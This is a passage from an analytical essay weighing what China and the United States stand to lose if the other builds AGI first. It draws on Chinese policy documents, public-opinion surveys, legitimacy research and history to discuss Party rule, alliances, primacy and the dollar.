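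If Bessent is right, the military agreement goes further than the one in Lima, where Xi and Biden affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua mentions neither the military agreement nor the guardrails. Until the two governments publish a joint text, an analyst should assume only that both want to talk about AI risks and to be seen keeping humans in charge.

The meeting was also an unplanned test of the fourth red line. Three days earlier, on November 16, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures. But Xi broke almost five decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at the airport and hugged him there, according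 to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In Xinhua's account of their meeting, Xi warned Trump about Taiwan and didn't mention the right to development.

Xi may have been acting tactically. An economist quoted by The Straits Times describes Trump as Xi's "best option", because others in the administration are pushing for the curbs. The trade truce also runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so China may still retaliate. But so far, China has responded with trade measures and hospitality when Americans have crossed this line.

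### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

An American lead in AGI will frighten Chinese leaders less if they don't think AGI is near or don't much care about it. Specialists disagree about whether Chinese leaders see it this way. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that AGI has become an explicit goal of national policy. Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about getting AI into widespread use than about AGI. Rinehart and The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* both call the story of a shared race misleading.

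Jamestown relies on policy documents and institutions:

- A 2017 national plan named general AI models and theory as a research target.
- In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.
- The city promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai started its own program in April 2025.
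- In August 2025 the central government issued its "AI+" plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Rinehart relies mainly on the April 2025 Politburo session, from which Jamestown takes Xi's words on winning the advantage. Rinehart instead quotes the passages about industrial data, government procurement and education, and points to the state television headline calling for an "application-oriented approach". He also cites a report in the newsletter ChinaTalk that most delegates at the 2024 meeting of China's legislature saw AGI as a distant goal, though some had cheered for an AGI moonshot the year before.

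Xi did say both things in April 2025, so the session can't settle the matter. Jamestown's other evidence shows real support for AGI research, but some of it is weaker than the article suggests. Jamestown treats a 2018 speech by Xi as a blueprint but concedes that he didn't use the term. The article's quotations from the AI+ plan are about scientific models, AI agents and new kinds of company, none of which requires AGI. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks, so a province that holds a contest for *tongyong* applications may just want more software companies.

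Rinehart's evidence is dated, and the delegates he cites don't set AI policy. They met before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that persuaded many people that China could compete at the frontier. He wrote three months before the AI+ plan and more than a year before Xi asked in Shanghai how humans should get along with thinking machines.

The evidence suggests that China's government funds AGI research and wants to stay near the frontier, but focuses mainly on using AI.

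Rinehart begins with a question from Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University. Krejsa said that if Xi listened to what American laboratories say about transforming the economy, he ought to find their lead "nearly intolerable", and asked why it hasn't destabilized relations more. Xi may not believe the laboratories, may think China can catch up, or may be hiding his alarm. If the reason is disbelief, an impressive enough American system could change his mind within weeks, and his stake would then rise well before any white paper could reflect it.

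### When to believe a declaration

A leader who calls something vital might win a concession, and if he doesn't, he has usually lost very little. Overstating a threat can also help him get a bigger budget or embarrass his critics at home.

Chinese officials have applied the term "core interest" to more things over the years. In the early 2000s they used it mostly for Taiwan. By 2009 Dai was applying it to the political system and the economy. In 2010 American newspapers reported that Chinese officials had privately used it for the South China Sea, which the government never clearly confirmed. In 2013 a foreign ministry spokeswoman used it for the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus, and the ministry then softened her words in its published transcript. Because the term covers both the Party's survival and a few uninhabited islands, an analyst can't tell from it which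 of them China would fight for.

A government's public statements can also leave out things it would fight for. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense perimeter in Asia that did not include South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States was at war within days.

That October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing. American troops crossed, and before the end of the month Chinese troops were fighting in Korea. Zhou had named both the act and the response, and his government had already moved a large army to the border. Someone looking for a commitment today should look for the same specificity and preparation. Other good signs are that a government has sacrificed something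 for its position, or that its leaders say the same thing privately to their own officials year after year.

Taiwan does well on this test because a 2005 Chinese law authorizes "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, and China's armed forces have spent decades preparing to use them. The right to development does much worse because Chinese leaders haven't said which American action would go too far, and they have responded to American chip controls with controls of their own.

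America's commitment to staying ahead in AI is somewhere in between. The chip controls cost American companies sales, which is evidence of commitment, but the administration keeps changing its mind about how many chips to sell. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish, and that Trump acknowledges both views. A Chinese analyst would learn more about how much Washington values its lead from its next export license than from a speech.

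None of these texts or speeches names an AI capability that either government would use force to prevent. It would be a much more serious sign if either government announced, for example, that it would not let its rival build a system that could track its missile submarines, and then began preparing to attack the data centers involved.

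## Test how far Communist Party rule rests on growth, stability and national rejuvenation

An American AGI that slowed China's growth would endanger the Communist Party only if the Party needs growth to stay in power. Many people assume it does, because they think Chinese citizens tolerate one-party rule because it has made them richer, and will stop tolerating it when their incomes stop rising. A government has what political scientists call performance legitimacy when people accept it because it delivers results such as growth and order, although they never elected it.

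### Why the Party is still in power

Inequality in China rose quickly in the 1990s and 2000s, but the "social volcano" that many observers expected to threaten the Party did not erupt. Scholars still argue about why. In *Is It Me or the Economic System?*, Mazzocco and Kennedy list several explanations, including performance, nationalism and repression.

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao is a leading advocate of the view that Communist Party rule rests on the results it delivers. He traces this basis for rule to the Mandate of Heaven, the ancient doctrine that a dynasty could lose its right to rule by governing badly. He also thinks it makes a government fragile, because people who support a government for its results may turn on it when the results disappoint.

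In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2016), Bruce Dickson, a political scientist at George Washington University, found that support for the Party was associated with growth in people's own incomes, not with the growth rate of the economy around them. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) also identifies personal income growth as an important source of support. If they are right, the Party can survive slow GDP growth more easily than a nationwide fall in incomes.

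Elizabeth Perry of Harvard puts more weight on culture and ideology. Her book *Anyuan* (2012) describes how early Communist organizers used familiar rituals, stories and clothing to make a revolution imported from Russia feel Chinese. Other scholars credit Confucian respect for hierarchy. The political scientist Thomas Christensen emphasized nationalism in 1996, arguing that because the party was no longer communist, it had to be even more Chinese.

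Repression reduces the Party's need for public consent. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) describes two methods of controlling information that the political scientist Margaret Roberts has studied. "Friction" makes unwelcome information slow and tiresome to find, and "flooding" buries it under other material. Lynette Ong has shown that officials also use semi-private enforcers to intimidate people. This lets the Party distance itself from the violence.

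All these explanations could be partly true, but an American AGI would affect each source of support differently. It might damage the Party's reputation for results while giving nationalists a new reason to support the Party.

### What people tell pollsters

Harvard's Ash Center ran the longest independent survey of how Chinese people rate their government, interviewing more than 31,000 people face to face in eight waves between 2003 and 2016. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports that satisfaction with the central government rose from 86.1% to 93.1%. Satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 43.6% to 70.2%.

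Satisfaction rose fastest among poorer people and in inland regions, where the government was expanding public services. The share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32% in 2005 to 82.8% in 2011. Most of the extra gain among poorer and inland residents disappeared once the researchers controlled for local welfare spending, roads and the urban-rural income gap. People seem to credit the Party for clinics and roads, which it can keep providing for a while after growth slows.

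Turiel says in *Long-term survey reveals Chinese satisfaction* (2020) that the survey's sample leaves out migrants, a large gap because China has nearly 300 million rural migrant workers. The Chinese Commerce Ministry still reposted Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the findings on its website.

A bigger problem is that people may not tell a stranger what they think of a government that watches them. Carter, Carter and Schick, whose study Truex discusses, tried to get around this with a list experiment. They showed one group three harmless statements, and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for Xi. They asked only how many statements each person agreed with. If the first group agreed with 1.5 on average and the second with 2.2, the difference would mean that about 70% of people agreed with the sensitive statement, without anyone having revealed their own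 view of it.

The researchers ran the list experiments online in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time. When asked directly, about 95% of respondents supported Xi and almost 90% agreed that China's system of government is best. The list experiments put those figures at 65 to 70% and just over 50%. Nearly 40% indicated that fear of repression kept them from protesting. Even these results may overstate support for the Party, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either.

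Other list experiments have found a much smaller gap, or none. Truex thinks that surveys almost certainly inflate support for the Party but that support is still broad. He has never seen a survey that adequately represents Tibetans or Uyghurs.

More recent surveys found growing pessimism. *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, by Michael Alisky, Scott Rozelle and Martin Whyte, compares surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014 with three from 2023. Mazzocco and Kennedy report that over that period the share who agreed that effort is always rewarded in China fell from 62% to 28%. The share who thought lack of ability was an important reason for poverty fell from well over 60% in 2014 to 31% in 2023, by which time unequal opportunity had become the most common explanation.

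Some of this change may come from the surveys' method and timing. In the earlier surveys, interviewers met about 2,500 to 3,300 people in person. In 2023 the researchers reached between 7,500 and 13,000 people each time through the payment app Alipay, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese now more likely to blame being poor on inequality, unfair system*. People may be franker on a phone than with an interviewer. The 2023 respondents were also answering soon after China's harsh COVID lockdowns ended.

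The mood has been mixed since then. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy* reports that in spring 2025, 43% of respondents expected to be better off in a year and only 8% expected to be worse off. But Lenta.ru's *Жители Китая стали пессимистами из-за проблем в экономике* (2026) describes a September 2026 New York Times analysis of Chinese social media that found lasting pessimism. People who post about the economy aren't a representative sample, and someone can think the system is unfair but still expect their own income to rise.

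None of this evidence measures how likely the Party is to fall. Majority support doesn't rule out a coup, and loyal police can keep an unpopular government in power for decades. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed more than two-thirds of them. In China those insiders would include members of the Politburo, whom pollsters can't interview.

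Hidden discontent also makes a collapse hard to predict. The economist Timur Kuran argued that the revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise because people who disliked their governments had pretended otherwise, so each underestimated how many others would join a protest. The Party might be less secure than it looks for the same reason, but that has been true for decades.

### The slowdown as a test

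China's economy grew by 10.6% in 2010, 7.9% in 2012 and 6% in 2019, according to official figures. The government reported 5% growth for 2025, with youth unemployment at around 17%, according to Antena 3's *„Visul chinezesc” se micșorează pentru generația Z*.

Property did much worse. The giant developer Evergrande defaulted in 2021, and annual sales of new homes fell from about 18 trillion yuan that year to less than 10 trillion in 2024. Many families keep most of their savings in their homes. Semafor's *A quarter of Chinese firms expected to report net losses for 2025* (2026) links the downturn to weak consumer spending and a record share of listed companies losing money.

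The Party and Xi both stayed in power throughout. The largest open challenge came in November 2022, when people in several cities protested against COVID lockdowns. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within about two weeks.

The Harvard survey covers only the first part of the slowdown, but it allows a rough comparison between growth and satisfaction.

| Year | Official growth | Satisfied with central government | Satisfied with township government |
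|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10% | 86% | 44% |
| 2005 | 11% | 81% | 56% |
| 2007 | 14% | 92% | 61% |
| 2011 | 10% | 92% | 64% |
| 2015 | 7% | 93% | 55% |
| 2016 | 7% | 93% | 70% |

Growth halved between 2007 and 2016, but satisfaction with the central government hardly changed. Its lowest point came in 2005, during a boom.

This could mean that the Party doesn't depend much on growth. It has also survived much worse. Official figures show output falling by more than a quarter in 1961, during a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, growth dropped to about 4%, and it stayed there in 1990.

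Or it could mean that growth never fell far enough to test whether support depends on it. An economy growing 5% a year doubles in about 14 years. Most Chinese families could still expect to live better than their parents, and the government had used the boom years to build a welfare system. Cunningham and colleagues warn that people used to rising living standards will expect them to keep rising, so slower growth could still erode support.

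The official figures may also be too high. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, put growth in 2024 at 2.4 to 2.8%, about half the official rate. If Rhodium is right, the Party's rule has already withstood slower growth than the table suggests.

The Party survived a halving of China's growth rate, so it would probably also survive an American AGI that only made China grow more slowly. Years of falling incomes would be more dangerous for the Party. The famine is a poor guide to how it would fare then, because the Party of 1961 had not promised people the standard of living they now expect.

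### Growth: richer than before, poorer than America

A long American lead in AGI could leave China's economy 50% larger than it is today but much smaller relative to America's. If Dickson is right about incomes, ordinary Chinese people might not blame the Party for this relative decline.

In Feng's (2024) radio report *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows*, Ren Mu, who teaches international affairs at Texas A&M University, says that Chinese people didn't really care about inequality as long as they could advance in absolute terms. The remark was about inequality within China, and people seem likely to care even less about the gap with Americans, whom most of them never meet. American output per person is already about six and a half times China's at market exchange rates, and ten years of 10% American growth against 4.5% in China would raise that to about 11 times.

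East Germany is a warning against taking too much comfort from this. Its people were much richer in 1989 than in 1950, but they could watch West German television and see how far behind they were. When Hungary opened its border with Austria, thousands of them left. Unlike East Germany's rulers, the Chinese Communist Party can rely on its country's own army rather than foreign troops, and few Chinese people could simply move to America. But the few who could might matter a lot. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, writes in *Sino–US Strategic Competition in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that losing mathematical and AI talent to America could decide the contest.

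An American AGI could also reduce Chinese incomes by taking export markets. China's trade surplus in goods was about $1.2 trillion in 2025, or 6% of its economy. If American robots could make cars and solar panels more cheaply than Chinese factories, China would need its own consumers to buy much more. Private consumption is below 40% of China's GDP, compared with 50 to 70% in the G7 countries, according to Semafor. Years of official efforts to raise it have had little effect. Losing export markets is a more serious danger to the Party than falling behind in a ranking of economies, though it would take years to happen and China could respond by copying the robots.

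Even serious economic trouble might not make Xi more willing to fight. Some American policymakers think he might invade Taiwan to distract a discontented public. Truex has never found this argument "remotely convincing" and thinks Xi would make any such decision mainly because of his own ambitions.

### Stability and the fear of regime change

The Party's leaders have worried about foreign subversion since the 1950s, when US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles hoped that communist countries would change from within. Chinese officials still call this "peaceful evolution". In 2013 an internal Party notice, Document No. 9, warned officials about Western ideas of constitutional democracy and journalism.

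Xi's explanation of the Soviet collapse fits this pattern. In a speech to officials in December 2012, he reportedly blamed it on wavering ideals and the Soviet party's loss of control over the army. A leader who believes this may worry less about a year of 3% growth than about whether his officers and officials are loyal to the party and believe in its ideals.

CNAS lists influence over the global information environment as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power. Journalists exerted this kind of influence on a small scale in 2012, when Bloomberg and The New York Times published investigations into the wealth of Chinese leaders' families. China blocked both websites. An American AGI might use stolen records to investigate thousands of officials in the same way, then send the findings to each official's rivals in fluent Chinese.

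Messages from an American AGI would still have to reach Chinese people and persuade them. The Party controls China's networks, and its own AI would help it find and block the messages. Many Chinese people might also dislike the United States. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports that the Chinese public sees the United States as a threat to national security. In an older survey covered by ChinaFile's *What's China's Mood Under Xi?*, 79% of respondents wanted to protect their way of life from foreign influence.

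Not everyone who dislikes the Party wants what Americans might offer. Truex cites a study by Jee and Zhang in which about 42% of the people surveyed opposed the current authoritarian system, but about half of those also rejected multi-party democracy. That leaves roughly a fifth of the population who might welcome an American campaign's message, and some of them would resent foreign help. A campaign might do more damage by making Party leaders suspicious of one another than by appealing to the public.

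America could also use force. In January 2026 American troops seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and took him to the United States, and his vice president took over. Czin and Matthias argue in *Occidental Fall* that the raid probably confirmed what China's leaders already thought of Trump. China's nuclear weapons protect Xi from a similar raid. If an American AGI could disable those weapons, Xi would lose that protection. The Pentagon says it doesn't need regime change in Beijing, but a later president could change that policy faster than China could rebuild its deterrent.

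This danger looks remote as long as China can retaliate. But a Party leader may give it more weight than an outsider would, because it threatens the Party's rule directly, while slower growth threatens that rule only if the public reacts.

### The promise of national rejuvenation

National rejuvenation is the Party's goal of restoring China to wealth, strength and international standing by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, and Xi has linked that goal to AI. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati writes that China's leaders treat AI as a route to rejuvenation and a cure for everything from an aging population to climate change. A 2017 government plan set a target of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. That target would look embarrassing if an American laboratory announced AGI in 2029.

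In a 2023 speech to new members of the Central Committee, the body of several hundred senior officials below the Politburo, Xi contrasted "the rise of the East" with the decline of the West. Czin and Matthias think he wanted to motivate the officials. An American AGI might therefore do its first damage inside the Party, among ambitious people who have staked their careers on China's rise.

But the Party's story about American decline is very hard to disprove. Czin and Matthias find that Chinese commentators treat both American activity abroad and American withdrawal as signs of decline. Xi gave his speech only months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and just after abandoning the zero-COVID policy that state media had presented as proof of China's superiority.

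Di has already provided an excuse the Party could use if the United States built AGI. He calls the dream of superintelligence a comfort for American companies under pressure from Chinese competitors, and he expects the American AI bubble to burst. This position would be hard to maintain if an American system began to cure diseases and win wars. But CNAS points out that AGI may emerge gradually, with no observable moment of success, in which case Chinese officials could deny that it existed or claim to have it too.

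The Chinese public may not insist that China come first. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* finds people split over whether China should share world leadership or dominate, and about one in ten want it to have no leadership role.

Unification with Taiwan is a more specific part of the promise. If AGI helped America defend the island, China might have to give up on taking it by force. Truex cites a survey of more than 2,000 people by Liu and Li in which 55% found armed unification acceptable, but 55% also accepted the status quo and only 22% accepted de facto separation. So many Chinese people might tolerate an American AGI that made an invasion hopeless, while one that encouraged Taiwan to declare independence would cause far more anger. The survey used an online panel, and respondents may have felt pressure to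 sound patriotic.

Nationalism could protect the Party if people blamed America for their troubles. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, surveyed 2,506 people in late 2025 and found them willing to make sacrifices in a new trade war rather than give in.

Nationalism could turn against a government that looked weak. In 1919, students in Beijing protested against their own government after the Versailles peace conference awarded Germany's former possessions in Shandong to Japan. Two years later, leading figures from that movement founded the Chinese Communist Party. The party's present leaders know this history well and have it taught in schools.

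### Dangers from anyone's AGI

If a Chinese AGI would put the same people out of work as an American one, their unemployment is not a reason for China to stop an American laboratory. Some writers make the usual mistake in estimating China's stake, which is to count everything AGI might do to Chinese society as a loss from American success.

Suppose AGI would eliminate 50 million jobs in China if America built it first and 40 million if China did. Only the difference, 10 million jobs, counts toward what China stands to lose from America building it first. An analyst who counted all 50 million would greatly exaggerate how much China could gain by sabotaging American data centers.

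Beijing can keep American AI out of Chinese offices, but it is urging its own companies to automate. The government's AI+ plan aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though Arcesati regards these numbers more as signals to officials and companies than as real targets. When robotaxis owned by the Chinese company Baidu spread through Wuhan in 2024, a local taxi company complained to the authorities that they were taking its drivers' livelihoods.

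Arcesati writes that the risk of AI unemployment has slowly entered official debate in China. Di is much blunter than most officials. He expects AI to destroy jobs without creating many new ones, because robots will build and repair the robots. Cars, he argues, replaced coachmen but created even more jobs for drivers, mechanics and road workers. He thinks work will become a privilege, and that AI in China will hit science and engineering graduates especially hard.

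Di, a professor with frequent contact with Chinese officials, also predicts more social conflict. He expects "distribution according to disruption" rather than the distribution according to need that Marx imagined in a rich communist society. The groups that most alarm the ruling class would get the largest subsidies, which would give every unhappy group a reason to make trouble.

Di doesn't estimate how many jobs will disappear or when. He also doubts that AGI will ever arrive, though specialized systems might be enough to cause the unemployment he describes. In China's last great wave of layoffs, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, state companies shed close to 30 million workers. The Party survived many local protests, partly because private companies were hiring. If Di is right, they won't be hiring next time. Asia Society's *Can Beijing Contain Public Frustration over High Inequality*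 reports that more than 200 million Chinese people already do precarious gig work.

Chinese AI models could also weaken the Party's control over information. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", but developers can't foresee every question, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its restrictions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But AI also helps the Party censor information and watch people, so its overall effect could be to strengthen or weaken the Party's control.

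| Danger to the Party | If America gets AGI first | If China gets AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rank in the world | Likely with a long lead | Unlikely |
| Lost export markets | Possible | Less likely, and exports might grow |
| Foreign-backed subversion | More dangerous | Less dangerous |
| Mass unemployment | Possible, especially if China automates to keep up | Possible, and perhaps sooner |
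| Chatbots that escape censorship | Possible, from foreign and Chinese models | Possible, mainly from Chinese models |

AGI could cause unemployment in both countries whichever one builds it, but who owns it can affect how well the Party copes. If Chinese companies owned the world's most profitable AI, the government could tax them to support people without work, and it would have less money for this if American companies earned those profits instead. An estimate of what China stands to lose from an American AGI should include that lost revenue, but not the unemployment that a Chinese AGI would also have caused.

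## Test what American leaders would lose with primacy, alliances and technological preeminence

In most cases, American leaders stand to lose their country's primacy to a Chinese AGI, along with the alliances and technological lead that support it. Primacy means being the most powerful state, with the greatest say over international rules. A Chinese AGI wouldn't by itself remove an American president or suspend the Constitution. Presidents have defended primacy for so long that they rarely explain what it is for. An analyst can start by asking what the United States gets from being first that it wouldn't get from being second.

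### What primacy delivers

The dollar's benefits are the easiest to count. In April 2025 the dollar was on one side of 89% of the world's currency trades, and central banks held more than half of their foreign reserves in it. Foreign demand for dollars lets the American government borrow a little more cheaply. Economists disagree about how much, but a discount of a quarter of a percentage point would save about $75 billion a year on roughly $30 trillion of debt. That is less than a tenth of American military spending. Washington can also use the dollar as a weapon, because a bank cut off from dollar payments can barely do business abroad.

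A Chinese AGI wouldn't necessarily end the dollar's dominance. China is already the world's largest exporter of goods, but the yuan makes up only about 2% of central bank reserves, partly because Beijing restricts how much money can cross its borders. China would have to relax those limits before the yuan could replace the dollar, and rich Chinese families might then move their savings out of the Party's reach. Reserve currencies also change slowly. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, but the pound stayed ahead of the dollar in central bank reserves until the 1920s.

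Military access is more vulnerable. The United States keeps about 55,000 troops in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, counts more than 700 American bases abroad and only one Chinese base, in Djibouti, though Chinese forces also use a naval base in Cambodia. American forces need the host country's permission to stay or to launch operations from its territory. In 1991 the Philippine Senate refused to renew the lease on the American naval base at Subic Bay, and the navy left the next year. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey.

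A long Chinese lead in AGI would give more governments a reason to refuse to host American forces. If Fearon is right that AGI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in a war, residents of a Japanese town might decide that the nearby American base made them a target for missiles it couldn't stop.

Some of America's influence over international rules is written into institutions. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. China couldn't end this veto through economic growth alone, because changing the voting shares also takes 85%. But it could lend through its own banks, which would leave the Fund with less to decide.

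America's newer influence comes from technology that other countries need. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan limited sales of chipmaking equipment to China after the United States pressed them to. China has similar power over rare earth magnets. After it began requiring export licenses for some of them in April 2025, a shortage stopped production at a Ford factory in Chicago for a week. If Chinese companies owned the only AGI, Beijing could set conditions on access to a technology far more useful than magnets.

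The United States and China have less influence over the rules for military AI than their size suggests, so Washington has less of it to lose. Drexel writes in *Promethean Rivalry* that technical ability and diplomatic weight give the two countries more say than anyone else, but that less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield.

Suppose that after ten years of AGI, China's economy had grown to be about a third larger than America's, and both sides could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The effects might look like this.

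| What primacy delivers | After a ten-year Chinese lead |
|---|---|
| Cheap borrowing and financial sanctions | Mostly intact unless China frees its currency, though sanctions would be easier to evade |
| Bases and access abroad | At risk in Asia, depending on the hosts |
| Vetoes in existing institutions | Intact, but worth less if China builds alternatives |
| Control over technology that others need | Largely in Chinese hands |
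| Conventional military superiority | Probably gone in the western Pacific, and perhaps further away |

### How much first place is worth

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, political scientists at Dartmouth College, defend America's role overseas, which they call deep engagement, in *America Abroad* (2016). They argue that American troops and promises keep countries in Europe and Asia from arming against one another, which makes wars less likely and gives fewer governments a reason to build nuclear weapons. Countries that depend on American protection also tend to cooperate more in economic negotiations. Hal Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, adds that a retreat would save less than its supporters hope, because returning to fight a war costs more than preventing one.

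Barry Posen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the United States would be safe without most of this. In *Restraint* (2014) he points to the country's wide oceans, weak neighbors and nuclear weapons. He argues that primacy provokes other powers to resist, lets rich allies spend too little on defense, and tempts some of them to take risks at American expense. Stephen Walt of Harvard makes a similar case in *The Hell of Good Intentions* (2018) and blames the pursuit of primacy on a foreign policy establishment whose members build careers on American activism abroad.

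The economic evidence is disputed too. Daniel Egel and colleagues at RAND estimated in 2016 that halving America's overseas security commitments could reduce its GDP by as much as $490 billion a year, several times what the cuts would save. But the United States tends to protect countries it already trades with, so it is hard to tell how much of the trade depends on the protection. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, found in 2013 that military primacy brings few economic benefits unless a country also leads economically. If he is right, a president who lost the economic lead to China would gain less from keeping the military one.

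A Chinese AGI would divide the advocates of restraint. The oceans that Posen says protect the United States would still be there. But in 2016 Walt and John Mearsheimer, of the University of Chicago, wrote that the United States should still prevent any country from dominating Northeast Asia, and that China's neighbors might need American help to contain it. They worry that a power with no rivals in its own region would be free to cause trouble in America's. A ten-year Chinese lead in AGI would create almost exactly the situation they think the United States should work to prevent.

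The two schools would therefore disagree about how much a president stands to lose from the same Chinese success. Brooks and Wohlforth would count the loss of a system that keeps the peace on two continents. Posen would subtract from any loss the money the United States would save and the wars it would avoid by leaving that system. Trump's strategy documents draw on both schools, since they reject permanent domination but still call for the world's strongest military.

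### How the alliances might shrink

The usual argument about alliances is that a Chinese lead would make American promises to defend Asian partners look weaker, the partners would hedge or build their own nuclear weapons, and the American alliance network would shrink. Historical evidence supports some of these steps better than others.

The United States has made a weaker promise to Taiwan than to Japan and South Korea. Treaties commit it to defend both of those countries. It has no such treaty with Taiwan, only a 1979 law under which it sells the island weapons and treats an attack as a matter of "grave concern". American presidents have mostly left open whether they would fight for Taiwan.

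A Chinese lead would probably weaken all of them. Extended deterrence is a promise to defend allies, including with nuclear weapons. It has always been hard to believe, because the protector could lose its own cities by keeping the promise. In 1961, after the Soviet Union built missiles that could reach America, the French president Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether he would really trade New York for Paris. The political scientist Daryl Press studied several crises in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) and concluded that leaders judge a threat mainly by the other side's present power and interests, not by whether it kept its word in the past. A rival's AGI would change the present balance of power, and America's decades of loyalty to its allies might not make up for that.

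Evidence also suggests that allies hedge when they doubt American protection. President Richard Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions from South Korea in 1971, and the South Korean government began a secret nuclear weapons program soon afterward. It gave up the program a few years later under American pressure. After South Vietnam fell in April 1975, the Philippines and Thailand both opened diplomatic relations with Beijing by the end of July, and most American troops left Thailand the next year at its government's request.

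The Asan Institute, a research organization in Seoul, found in 2025 that 76% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Supporting them in a poll is easier than building them, which could bring sanctions and a crisis with China. Japan has a large stock of separated plutonium and the engineers to make weapons from it, but most of its public has opposed nuclear weapons since Hiroshima.

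But an ally can hedge without leaving the alliance. Walt showed in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that threatened states usually join forces against the source of the threat instead of siding with it. A stronger China could therefore push Japan closer to the United States, provided Japan still thought American help was worth having. An ally can also get a stronger American commitment by voicing its doubts publicly. In January 2023 South Korea's president said that his country might build nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later the United States offered South Korea a larger role in nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build them.

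The last step, from hedging to a smaller alliance network, has the weakest support. France built nuclear weapons and withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, but it stayed in the alliance. Britain has nuclear weapons and is one of America's closest allies. SEATO, the Southeast Asian alliance, dissolved after the Vietnam War, but Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines kept their alliances with the United States.

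Losing an ally this way would take several uncertain steps, so it is less likely than any one of them. Suppose that a long Chinese lead has an 80% chance of seriously weakening the American promise to one ally. If the promise weakens, the ally has a 40% chance of moving toward China instead of arming itself alongside the United States, and if it moves, a 25% chance of ending the alliance. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 8%. These numbers are invented, and the allies' decisions would affect one another, because South Korea would find it much harder to stay if Japan had left. Still, a president who assumed that the whole network would automatically collapse would greatly overestimate what he stood to lose.

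AGI might strain American alliances in a way that earlier weapons did not, because allies could rent China's AI more easily than they could buy its submarines. If a Chinese system ran hospitals and factories far better than the American alternative, Japanese companies would want it. Washington would object, as it did when its allies bought telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Britain agreed in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G network, but Huawei's equipment wasn't ten years ahead of its competitors'. Allies might be less willing to give up a Chinese AI system with that kind of lead.

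### Technological preeminence

Americans experienced a small version of this loss in January 2025. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to need much less computing power than American models, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, a record for any company. Nvidia had recovered its losses by that summer. But a Chinese AGI might do far more damage to American savings, because a few technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main American share index. That damage could come within hours, while China would need years to build an economic lead.

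The loss can also hurt a president politically. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans feared that they had fallen behind. The government responded by creating NASA and paying for more science education. In 1960 Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", although the United States was actually ahead in missiles, and he narrowly beat Eisenhower's vice president. Second place in 1957 did the country little lasting harm, but it may have hurt Eisenhower's party in that election.

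American officials don't agree on what preeminence in AI means. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety would be letting any other nation set the global standard. By these measures, China could win without AGI by selling cheaper models to more people.

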